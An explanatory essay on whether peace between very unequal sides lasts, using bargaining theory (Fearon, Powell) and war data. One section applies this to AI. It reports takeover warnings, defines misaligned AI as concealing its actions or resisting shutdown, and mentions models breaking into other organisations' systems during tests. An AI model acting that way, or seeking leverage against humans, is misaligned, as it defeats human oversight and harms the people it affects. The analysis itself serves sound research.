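# Can a lasting peace survive a large imbalance of power?

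## What is the difference between peace and domination?

A peace between unequal sides is a period without fighting in which one side could do far more harm to the other than it would suffer in return. Empires and their provinces, large states and their small neighbours, and governments and the minorities under them have lived this way, some for centuries and some for a few years. Political scientists study these arrangements mainly through bargaining theory and war statistics, and philosophers through the ideas of consent and freedom. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken up the same question because some of them expect AI systems to become more powerful than humans.

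Peace is hard to tell from domination because both can look equally quiet. People in a province who pay their taxes and don't revolt may be content with their rulers, may hate them and be waiting for their army to leave, or may have no means left to revolt. Counting battles would not distinguish these cases, since none of them involves any. Asking the inhabitants would be of limited help, because people who fear a ruler have good reason to tell strangers that they are happy.

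### Accepted peace, coerced peace and full domination

One way to tell peace from domination is to ask whether the weaker side would try to overturn the terms if it had a fair chance of succeeding. In an *accepted peace*, it would not. Denmark accepted its border with Germany in this sense. Plebiscites had set the border in 1920, and when Britain asked in 1946 whether Denmark wanted to change it, the Danish government declined, even though Germany was beaten and under occupation.

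In a *coerced peace* the weaker side keeps still only because resistance would cost too much. Hungary stayed quiet for three decades after Soviet tanks crushed its uprising of 1956, and gave up one-party rule in 1989, once Moscow had made clear that the tanks would not come again. A wish to overturn the terms that nobody acts on while the odds are bad is a *dormant grievance*. (Real cases are mixed. Plenty of Hungarians had made some kind of terms with the regime by the 1970s, and a peace can rest partly on acceptance and partly on fear.)

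*Full domination* means that one side has lost all capacity to resist and has no means of rebuilding it. This happened to Carthage in 146 BC, when Rome destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

Acceptance and coercion work through what the weaker side wants, whereas full domination limits what it can do. A fully dominated people would stay quiet whether they were miserable or content. The stronger side may find full domination attractive for this reason, but an observer can't infer from its persistence whether the weaker side consents.

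In *Of the Best State of a Dominion*, a chapter of the *Political Treatise* he left unfinished at his death in 1677, Spinoza wrote that a commonwealth whose subjects refrain from taking up arms only out of terror is "free from war" but does not have peace. He thought a free people is guided more by hope and a conquered one more by fear. He found no essential difference in right between dominion over a free people and dominion over a conquered one, but he held that the means of preserving them are very different. Spinoza was writing about rulers and subjects, not rival states, but this last point bears on any unequal peace. If he was correct, what makes such a peace last depends on the kind of peace it is.

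Having power over someone is not enough for domination. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for the sake of their skills and careers. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and on the view he draws from the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone can dominate others without using that power. By that standard, most coerced peaces are already a kind of domination. *Full* domination is narrower, because a side can live under illegitimate power and still have considerable means to resist.

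### Negative and positive peace

"Peace" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and their usual names, "negative peace" and "positive peace", come from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. He popularised the distinction, but George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* traces it back to Martin Luther King's letter from Birmingham jail. According to *On Johan Galtung's Approach to Peace Studies*, in 1967 Galtung used "negative peace" to mean the absence of organised, collective violence between large groups such as nations, classes or ethnic groups, and "positive peace" to mean cooperation and integration between societies.

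Two years later, Galtung (1969) redefined the distinction using a much broader idea of violence. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* counts as violence anything that keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because it happens despite modern medicine, while a death from it in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable and so was not. Galtung called violence personal when someone commits it, and structural when no one does and the harm comes from how a society distributes resources and power. His example of structural violence was a society whose upper class lives twice as long as its lower class. Negative peace is then the absence of personal violence, and positive peace, which he also called social justice, is the absence of structural violence.

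To ask whether a peace is stable is to ask whether organised violence will return, which is a question about negative peace, roughly in the 1967 sense. Researchers can date the outbreak of a war, whereas people disagree about when a society has become just. Galtung saw that if peace means only that nobody is attacking anybody, "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". He also warned that scholars who study only personal violence drift towards approving of any society with law and order. His warning is a good reason not to treat "peaceful" as praise, but a weaker reason to include justice in the definition. If peace has to be just, we can no longer ask whether an unjust peace lasts, and some unjust arrangements plainly do last.

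Positive peace differs from accepted peace, because people may accept an order that gives them short lives and little say, or reject a fair one. Galtung would also have objected to some ways of gaining acceptance, because he counted lies and indoctrination as psychological violence.

His paper also has a term for the condition underneath a coerced peace, *latent* violence, which exists when the situation is so unstable that a small challenge would set off killing. He compared the personal violence inside a law-and-order society to the work stored in a compressed mattress spring, which "only shows when the mattress is disintegrating". The comparison fits a dormant grievance, but it also suggests that the pressure never fades, a factual claim that has to be checked case by case.

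### The capacity to resist

Whether a coerced side has become fully dominated depends on its capacity to resist, which has four parts: the ability to fight, to withhold something the stronger side needs, to leave or find allies, and to organise. Organising matters largely because the other three depend on it. For example, ten thousand workers may all be willing to strike, but they will keep working if they cannot find out whether the others would join them.

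According to Roman tradition, several of these worked together in 494 BC without any fighting. The plebeians, whom the city needed as soldiers, left Rome as a group and stayed away until the patricians granted them their own officers, the tribunes.

The weaker side's *leverage* is the loss it could cause by such means. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) traces human leverage over AI to two sources, the AI's dependence on what humans supply and the harm humans could do to it if bargaining failed. These correspond to withholding and fighting. Allies and organisation would add to both. Bales points out that if several AI systems competed for power, humans might side with some of them against others.

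Leverage also depends on the stronger side. Mohseni measures the cost that humans can impose against what the AI could produce with all resources at its disposal. The same act of sabotage therefore counts for less against a more productive AI, so humans could lose leverage even if they keep all their weapons. Withholding can fail in a similar way. Biologists find that mutualisms, relationships between species that benefit both, often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

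Domination comes in degrees, and Carthage experienced several of them. The peace of 201 BC took away most of its fleet and barred it from making war without Rome's consent, but let it keep its walls, trade and government. In 149 BC the Carthaginians handed over their remaining arms on Roman orders, learned that they must also abandon the city, and refused. They made new weapons and held out for three years. Disarmament had not fully dominated them, because they still had the skills, walls and working government they needed to rearm. Rome ended their resistance only by destroying them as a community.

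Full domination is the far end of a scale. The philosopher David Hume imagined creatures at that end, rational but too weak ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Most weaker sides in history have had more power than that, and a peace that leaves the weaker side with a tenth of its capacity is still different from one that leaves it with none.

### Imbalance and shift

A *power imbalance* is a standing difference in what two sides could do to each other in a conflict. A *power shift* is a change in that difference over time. Either can exist without the other. France has been much stronger than Luxembourg for as long as Luxembourg has been independent, and the gap has hardly changed. Two equally strong rivals have no imbalance today, but if one is industrialising faster, a large shift is under way.

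A steady imbalance of power endangers peace differently from a shifting one. When the imbalance is steady, both sides can estimate how a war would turn out and agree on terms to match, which is the starting point of the bargaining model of war. When power is shifting, terms that fit the two sides' strength today will not fit it in ten years. Mohseni takes from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell the point that the side gaining strength cannot convincingly promise to keep the present deal once it is stronger, so the side losing strength may attack early, before its chances get worse. When a war is blamed on inequality between the sides, it therefore matters whether that inequality was changing at the time, because a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

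### Lasting, peaceful, good

Whether an arrangement lasts, whether it is peaceful, and whether it is good for the weaker side are separate questions that people often confuse, and almost any combination of answers is possible.

An order can last without being peaceful. Slavery in the American South lasted for more than two centuries, with routine whippings and killings. Finland under the tsars kept its own laws and church from 1809, and was quiet and increasingly prosperous until the Russian government began to dismantle its autonomy in 1899. The terms suited Finland, the weaker side, but that did not stop Russia from breaking them.

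A peace can be acceptable to the weaker side and still be bad for it. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year. An army that could burn all but 40 of them arrives and offers to leave the fields alone in return for 50 sacks a year. The village agrees, since keeping 50 is better than keeping 40. Both sides prefer this peace to a fight, but the village is left with half as much grain as it had before the army came.

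Mohseni makes the general point using two benchmarks. The *disagreement point* is what each side would end up with if bargaining failed (40 sacks for the village). The second benchmark is what each side would have if the two had never met (100 sacks). Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, and a stronger party that can impose costs may push that point far below the second benchmark. An agreement can then be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave the weaker party worse off than if there had been no contact. Agreeing to a deal is also not enough for an accepted peace, since the village would stop paying the day it could beat the army.

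The partnership between animal cells and mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy, is among the most durable between very unequal partners. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, and most of their genes have moved into the nucleus of the host cell. Mohseni notes that this transfer put the host in control. Because mitochondria cannot have grievances, the example shows only that dependence and lost independence can be stable, not whether a people could be content with them.

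### Why the question arises for AI

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society, for example by concealing what it has done or resisting shutdown. A system does not need to be conscious to have goals in this sense, as long as it acts as if it pursued them.

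An *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over the main decisions of human society in a way that humans cannot reverse, with or without violence. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a similar account in Toronto in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he described AI systems that pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and said a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the United States Army. People can also lose control in other ways. A small group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

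The question of peace with AI arises because the imbalance of power might become very large, and soon. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reported in October 2026 that Christiano saw a real chance of AI systems emerging within six to 18 months that were so capable that, if they fought openly against humans, "it would be very hard for humanity to prevail". He was describing what AI systems could do, not what they would want. In his lectures he went further and called the risk of a takeover within three years high, while conceding, in Infobae's account, that any number he gave was a subjective opinion. In September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

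Other experts are less alarmed. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the same international safety report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That assessment dates from February 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The incidents make it look somewhat out of date, but they do not show that any AI could defeat a government.

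The size of the power gap matters as much as its direction. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. With a smaller imbalance, an AI deciding whether to try would face a much more complicated choice, because humans would still have some leverage. Humans hold most of the power at present, so AI could become the far stronger side only through a shift in power, during which humans would have to decide how far to trust the promises of a party that was still growing stronger.

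## Why would a much stronger side settle instead of taking everything?

Even a side that is almost certain to win a war loses lives and money by fighting it. If the stronger side can get most of what it wants by agreement, it avoids those losses, and the weaker side avoids its own. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars still happen when both sides know beforehand that they will suffer such losses, and so should prefer to agree at once on roughly the division that war would bring about. His model of what prevents such agreements also shows what terms a weak side can expect.

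### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize, such as a territory, worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting itself, both measured as fractions of the prize's value. On average, then, fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, and these values are their disagreement points.

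A deal gives A a share *x* and leaves B with 1 − *x*. A will accept if *x* is at least *p* − *a*. B will accept if 1 − *x* is at least 1 − *p* − *b*, which means *x* can be at most *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore do at least as well from a deal as from war if *x* is in the range from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, called the *bargaining range*.

The range has a width of *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war. Since wars always cost something, there is always some deal both sides prefer to fighting. The odds of winning do not affect the width. If A becomes stronger, the whole range shifts in A's favour, though it stops at 1 because A can't hold more than everything. An imbalance of power therefore sets the terms of the peace but does not by itself cause war.

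In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30.

Now suppose A is far stronger, with *p* = 0.95, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.03. War is worth 0.90 to A and 0.02 to B, so both would accept a deal that gives A between 0.90 and 0.98 of the prize and B the rest, between 0.02 and 0.10. B can keep as much as a tenth of the prize with only one chance in twenty of winning, because fighting would take 0.10 from A, 0.05 through the risk of defeat and 0.05 through losses from the war itself.

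Where the deal falls within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. If A can make a final offer that B must take or leave, A will offer B 0.02. If B can make the final offer, it will keep 0.10. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a compromise between these extremes, in which the two sides divide the prize in proportion to military strength. Here A would get 0.95 and B would get 0.05. If neither side would gain by striking first, this division needs no treaty to protect it, because each side prefers its share to a war. Their historical example of buying peace is Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

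If B holds 0.05 and a war would do it 0.03 worth of damage, it will prefer to fight once its chance of winning rises above 0.08. The peace is coerced, and B would reopen the terms after quite a small improvement in its odds.

The stronger side may also be generous because it doesn't care much about the prize. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides stand to gain, so *a* is large when A has little interest in winning, even if its army would suffer few losses.

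### A disarmed side

Suppose next that A disarms B completely, so that *p* = 1, and that crushing B would reduce A's payoff by only 0.001. War is then worth 0.999 to A, so A will concede at most 0.001. B has no chance of winning, so it would accept a settlement that gave it nothing.

Peace is still possible here, and neither side has any reason to break it, but B gets almost nothing from it. Disarmament has cut B's leverage to a hundredth of what it was in the previous example. A will settle because it prefers a deal to a war, but the deal gives it at least 99.9% of the prize. In Fearon's model, full domination is compatible with peace, and the weaker side's share depends almost entirely on whether it can still make a war damaging or risky for the stronger side.

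### Private information

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, something must prevent them from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon considered three possible obstacles: private information, commitment problems and goods that cannot be divided.

Each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other doesn't. In the $100 example, if both people were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they have a motive to lie. Each would get better terms by looking stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can take the other's word. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

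A large imbalance of power can make this problem worse, because a side that would lose little by fighting has less reason to be careful. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.9 but doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.02 or 0.08, and thinks both equally likely. B would concede 0.92 in either case. If A demands 0.98, B will give in half the time and fight half the time. If A's own losses from war would be only 0.01, demanding 0.98 is worth 0.935 to A on average, so A takes the risk. If A's losses would be 0.05, that demand is worth only 0.915, and A does better to ask for 0.92. Fearon proved more generally that if the side making the demand has small enough losses from war, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

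Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia but could hardly use it in the talks. The Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan in detail would have helped them defeat Japan.

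A weak side may even choose a war it expects to lose. In Fearon's examples, the Finns fighting the Soviet Union and the Chechens fighting Russia could gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

According to Baliga and Sjöström's survey, whether better diplomacy can secure peace depends on what the two sides are hiding. If they agree on the odds of winning and hide only their costs of fighting, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength, and both will accept. If they are hiding their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side must then get more than a weak one, and the only way to stop weak sides from posing as strong is to attach a risk of war to the larger share.

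Private information helps explain why many wars start, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubted that it could explain long ones. After a few years of fighting, each side has a good idea of what the other can do, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Powell also pointed out that learning about an opponent can make war more likely. British leaders in the 1930s made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as they found out.

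### Goods that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and two princes can't share a throne. Fearon accepted that indivisible goods could cause wars in principle but thought they rarely did in practice. The side that gives up the prize can usually take money or a concession on another issue instead. President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid fighting over it. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families.

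Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. The two sides could draw lots, using the same odds as a war. In the first unequal example, a draw that A wins 95% of the time is worth 0.95 to A and 0.05 to B, compared with 0.90 and 0.02 from fighting. Both would prefer the draw, even if neither could accept half of the prize. But the loser would still have an army and nobody could make it respect the result, so the underlying problem is keeping promises rather than dividing the prize.

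### When power is shifting

A *commitment problem* exists when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it. The most important source is a shift in power.

Suppose two sides are competing for an income of 1 per period, for this period and the next ten. The weaker side has a 0.4 probability of winning a war if it fights now, but only 0.05 if it fights in any later period. War costs it a one-time 0.1, and the winner keeps all the income from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 11 − 0.1 = 4.3 to the weaker side.

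The stronger side can offer at most all of the first period's income, which is 1. It can promise more for later, but the weaker side has no reason to believe it, because once the shift has happened, the stronger side will concede only what the weaker side could then get by fighting, which is 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to the weaker side, so it fights.

If the weaker side received 0.4 in every period, it would end up with 4.4 and the stronger side with 6.6, and both would do better than in a war. But from the second period on, the stronger side could cut the payment to 0.04, and the weaker side would gain nothing by fighting over it. The weaker side therefore can't rely on a promise of 0.4 unless something outside the deal holds the stronger side to it.

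A *preventive war* is one that a side starts because its position is about to get worse. Fearon argued that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Such a war can start even if neither side is mistaken about the other or unusually aggressive.

In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Fearon thought a Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argued that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war. He did not claim that it caused the First World War on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

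The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.05 as before, but in seven steps of 0.05, one each period. The stronger side can prevent a war by giving the weaker side 0.9 in the first period, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0.3 in the seventh, with very little after that. Each amount makes up for what the weaker side loses by waiting one more period. With the sudden fall, the stronger side would have to give 3.9 in the first period, but only 1 is available.

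In Powell's general version of this condition, war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. A side's power is what it could secure for itself by force, and the surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting both sides' power. Suppose war would also cost the stronger side 0.1. It could secure 6.5 by fighting now and 9.4 by fighting in the next period, so its power grows by 2.9. The surplus is only 0.2, the two sides' combined costs. Peace would be possible only if war cost the stronger side at least 2.8, or nearly three periods' income. If the weaker side could still do that much damage after the shift, it would have reason to expect decent treatment, and so less reason to attack beforehand.

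The same condition covers two other situations that Fearon had analysed separately. In one, the side that attacks first has a large advantage. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who both prefer living in peace to fighting a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell noted that a side that holds its fire gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

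In the other situation, the prize itself makes whoever holds it stronger. Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Baliga and Sjöström call a related problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders but made them richer and more dangerous.

But concessions of this kind don't always lead to war. In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that if each concession changes the military odds only slightly, the threatened side will keep conceding and never fight. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. Gradual concessions can therefore preserve peace, but the weaker side could give up a great deal without ever reaching a point at which fighting was worthwhile.

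Powell also identified a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. Eliminating an opponent can cost less than keeping it in check year after year. If a stronger side spends 0.03 of its income in each of eleven periods on guarding against a revolt, it spends 0.33 in all, more than the cost of a war it was sure to win for 0.1. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. This reason for war is strongest when the opponent is dangerous enough to need watching but weak enough to be beaten.

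Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the commitment account doesn't explain how wars end. If the problem is that nobody can trust the side gaining strength, fighting solves it only by destroying one side, yet most wars stop well short of that. The objection suggests that the simple model, in which the winner takes everything for good, exaggerates what a declining side can achieve by attacking, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of how such wars begin.

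### What the model assumes

Fearon treated each side as a single rational actor that dislikes the costs of war. Real governments contain rivals, and rulers may gain from a war that hurts their country. Powell showed how this can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that rulers take 70% of whatever their country holds while they are in office and 30% once they are out. If they settle, they have an even chance of staying in office, so they get 50% on average. If they win a war, their chance of staying rises to 90%, and they get 66% on average. If the country has a 95% chance of winning and the war destroys a tenth of the prize, fighting gives the rulers about 56% of the original prize on average. Settling would give them only 50%, even if the weaker side surrendered the entire prize.

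The assumption that leaders are rational is just as doubtful. If private information about military strength were a major cause of war, rational leaders would lower their estimates of their own chances whenever an opponent stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, and he suggested that errors of reasoning might matter more than private information when two sides disagree about their strength. Such errors are especially dangerous when the range of settlements both sides would accept is narrow, as in the first unequal example, where it is only 0.08 wide. If B puts its chance of winning at 0.15 when it is really 0.05, it will insist on at least 0.12, but A will not go above 0.10. An imbalance of power does not cause war by itself, but it often means the stronger side would lose little by fighting, so a smaller mistake can lead to war.

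A taste for revenge has a similar effect. Fearon left out sides that enjoy fighting for its own sake, but people who want to avenge their dead may value hurting the enemy even if they lose. If B values revenge at 0.09, the least it will accept rises from 0.02 to 0.11. No deal then satisfies both sides, so war is no longer a failure to find one. Baliga and Sjöström leave such cases out of their survey, though they note the economist Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can rule out any compromise.

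The model has limits even where its assumptions hold. Fearon conceded that states always have secrets and always lack a higher authority to enforce their agreements, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* draws the stronger conclusion that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model is more useful for identifying which changes make peace harder to keep than for predicting when peace will break down.

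A stronger side that cares about fairness may concede more than it has to. A weaker side that would rather fight than accept an insulting share can also get more, provided that A knows this and the demand is modest. In the first unequal example, if A knows B will reject anything below 0.08, A's best choice is to offer 0.08, but if B holds out for a quarter of the prize, A will fight. In the second example, the disarmed side can gain almost nothing by holding out, since A would rather crush it than give up more than 0.001.

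## Do very unequal sides keep the peace longer?

In the bargaining model, a side that becomes stronger gets better terms, but this alone doesn't change how likely war is. Researchers can compare the model with records of wars between states since 1816 and of civil wars since the 1940s that stopped and then restarted. Very unequal states seem to fight each other somewhat less often than equal ones, though the difference is small and may have little to do with power. Civil wars that one side wins restart less often than those that end in a negotiated settlement. This difference is larger, but it is based on a few dozen cases, and the losers may have kept the peace because they accepted the result or because they could no longer fight.

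### Equal power as a safeguard and as a danger

No world government protects states from each other, so balance-of-power theorists think peace is safest when rivals are about equally strong and neither can count on winning. If one state is much stronger than the rest, they argue, nobody can stop it from imposing its will. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski disagreed. In his *power transition theory*, set out in 1958, the strongest state arranges the international order to suit itself, and most other states are too weak to challenge it. War becomes likely when a country that dislikes the arrangement grows until it nearly matches or overtakes the leader. Germany's rise against Britain before 1914 is a standard example.

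Miles Williams points out in the online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* that the two theories lead to opposite advice. A government that believes in the balance of power should try to match its rivals, while one that believes in power transition should stay far ahead of them and make concessions to countries that are catching up. But Organski's theory is largely about shifts in power. He thought equality was dangerous because a rising country passes through it on the way up. A study that compares equal and unequal pairs of states without measuring whether the gap was growing or shrinking tests only part of his theory.

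Most such studies measure power with an index that averages a country's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, energy use, total population and urban population. The index leaves out morale, diplomacy, allies and how much of its strength a country is willing to use, so a ten-to-one lead doesn't mean a ten-to-one chance of winning a war. The United States was many times stronger than North Vietnam by these measures but still gave up the war.

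### Wars between states

*Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969* (Weede, 1976) offers some of the most direct support for peace through superiority. Erich Weede studied neighbouring Asian states because he thought they had more irreconcilable quarrels than neighbours elsewhere, and fewer multilateral arrangements to contain them. Limiting the study to neighbours was sensible, because relative power doesn't explain the peace between distant states such as Bolivia and Nepal. He argued that only a superiority of about ten to one substantially reduced the risk of war. The data largely supported him, but the result was statistically significant only in combination with other explanatory variables, and it comes from one region over twenty years.

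A high threshold makes some sense in bargaining terms. A country with half its neighbour's strength can hope that terrain, allies or luck will make up the difference, but few governments with a tenth of their neighbour's strength can expect to win. Large imbalances should therefore reduce the disagreements about strength that lead to war. But they also tend to narrow the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error. We can't determine from theory which effect is larger.

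*Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (Moul, 2003) found "very strong" evidence that near-equality encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. Moul thought earlier studies had gone wrong by treating nuclear deterrence as an ordinary balance of power, ignoring geography and alliances, and looking only at pairs of single states, and he corrected for these problems. His corrections involve judgements about particular cases, and the usual lists of great powers never include more than eight at once, so a few judgements could matter a good deal. The finding also doesn't extend to very weak states, because even the weaker side in each of these disputes was a great power.

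Williams analysed data on pairs of countries of every size from 1816 to 2014 in two ways. He found that the stronger country in a pair was more likely to start a military confrontation, but that more unequal pairs had fewer confrontations when he didn't consider who started them. He took the first result as support for balance-of-power theory and the second as support for power transition theory, and admitted he didn't really know why the results differed.

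Both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 equal pairs have 40 confrontations, with each side starting 20, and 1,000 unequal pairs have 30, with the stronger side starting 25 and the weaker side 5. Unequal pairs then have fewer confrontations, even though a country facing a weaker opponent starts more of them than a country facing an equal one. In this example, the weaker states' caution accounts for the whole reduction.

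The effects are also small. Williams estimates that a country ten times as strong as another has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it than an equally strong country. Being neighbours, by land or across a stretch of water, multiplies the odds by about 23.

In *Gravitating toward War*, Håvard Hegre (2008) modelled conflict on gravity, so that the risk rises with the size of the two countries and falls with the distance between them. Large, powerful countries have more reasons to fight and more means to do it. Hegre found that unequal pairs were less prone to conflict, but that the risk went up if one country became more powerful while the other stayed the same.

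Suppose two countries each have a strength of 10, and one grows to 100. The inequality by itself lowers the risk of conflict, but having a much more powerful country in the pair raises it, and Hegre found that the second effect was larger. So even though unequal pairs are more peaceful, a government can't conclude that arming would make peace safer.

In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler (2017) doubted that relative power had any effect on peace. The power gap between two countries, he observed, seldom changes much. States also tend to enter the international system in regional groups, as the former colonies of a continent did, and neighbours that start together tend to develop in similar ways. Equally powerful pairs are therefore often neighbours that became independent at about the same time, and they may fight for other reasons, such as borders they never agreed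 on. When Gibler accounted for the conditions under which states entered the system, the link between equality and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He also found no link between equality and war over that period.

Gibler's objection is serious for studies that compare different pairs of countries, because it gives a reason why equality and conflict would occur together even if neither caused the other. It is less damaging to Organski, who was mainly concerned with the rare cases in which the gap changes. Gibler also credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions. Unequal pairs could still be safer if there are many more of them. For example, if 900 out of 1,000 pairs are unequal and 1% of them go to war, while 4% of the 100 equal pairs do, there will be nine wars between unequal pairs and four between equal ones.

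The disagreement may partly come from measuring a country's strength at home rather than where it would fight. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, notes that scholars still have no consensus on whether equality or superiority is more likely to trigger military disputes. It argues that they have generally overlooked the *loss-of-strength gradient*, the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for the decline in a country's military strength with distance from home. If a country with a strength of 100 loses half of it on the way to a rival with a strength of 40, it arrives with 50, and its lead shrinks from 5:2 to 5:4. Britain was much stronger than Argentina when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but the islands are about 8,000 miles from Britain and a few hundred from Argentina.

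### Giving in without a fight

By Boulding's reasoning, battles occur where the two sides are about equally strong. If the attacker is clearly stronger even after distance has reduced its strength, the defender should give in without violence, so peace between unequal states may exist because the weaker side surrendered.

In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three governments gave way, Soviet troops marched in, and by August Moscow had annexed the countries. Finland had refused Soviet demands the previous autumn and had to fight. A list of wars therefore includes only one of these four confrontations, the one with Finland, which resisted and survived as a state. The other three pairs of countries count as peaceful up to 1940 and then drop out of the data, because the Baltic governments no longer existed.

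Studies of military disputes capture more coercion than studies of wars because they also count threats and shows of force. But both miss cases where a weak government gives in before anyone publicly threatens it. We would expect fewer wars between unequal states if the weaker states were content, but also if they regularly gave up things they valued to avoid wars they would lose.

### Civil wars that start again

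After a civil war, the two sides usually have to go on living in the same country, and how unequal they are depends partly on how the war ended. A victory leaves one side beaten and the other in control of the state, while a settlement leaves both as political forces, often still armed. Comparing how long peace lasts after victories and after settlements is therefore a very rough way to test whether it lasts longer between more unequal sides.

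The political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner argued in 1993 that peace should last longer after a victory than after a settlement, because the loser has little capacity left to restart the war. A settlement preserves both organisations, so either can go back to fighting. In his 1999 essay "Give War a Chance", the military strategist Edward Luttwak used similar reasoning to advise outsiders against stopping wars early. He thought that doing so prevents both decisive victory and exhaustion, either of which might have ended the war for good.

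*Ending Civil Wars* (Monica Duffy Toft, 2010) tests these arguments on 137 civil wars between 1940 and 2007, each of which killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. Toft counts a war as settled if neither side admitted defeat and both agreed on how to govern the country. War returned after 10 of 81 victories (12%) and 5 of 23 settlements (22%). The rate was highest after ceasefires that left the political dispute open, at 4 of 13 (31%).

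The raw difference depends on very few cases. If two of the five failed settlements (in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan) had held, settlements would have failed 13% of the time, almost the same as victories. In Toft's statistical model, which adjusts for the type of war and the number of deaths, a settlement raises the probability of renewed war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings. The gap in the raw counts is only about 7 points, so most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustments. When Toft added national income, the effect of settlements was no longer statistically significant, but income figures were missing for more than half of the wars.

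Two later studies used data with a much lower threshold, 25 deaths a year. In *Why peace endures*, Richard Caplan and Anke Hoeffler followed 205 periods of peace after civil conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2013, and estimated how the risk of renewed fighting at any given time depended on how the conflict had ended. In *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, a briefing paper for the German Development Institute, Joakim Kreutz (2015) examined 357 endings of civil conflicts in 99 countries between 1946 and 2012.

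| Study | How it measured failure | After victory | After settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toft | Share of wars that returned | 12% | 22% |
| Kreutz | Share that resumed within ten years | 39% | 52% |
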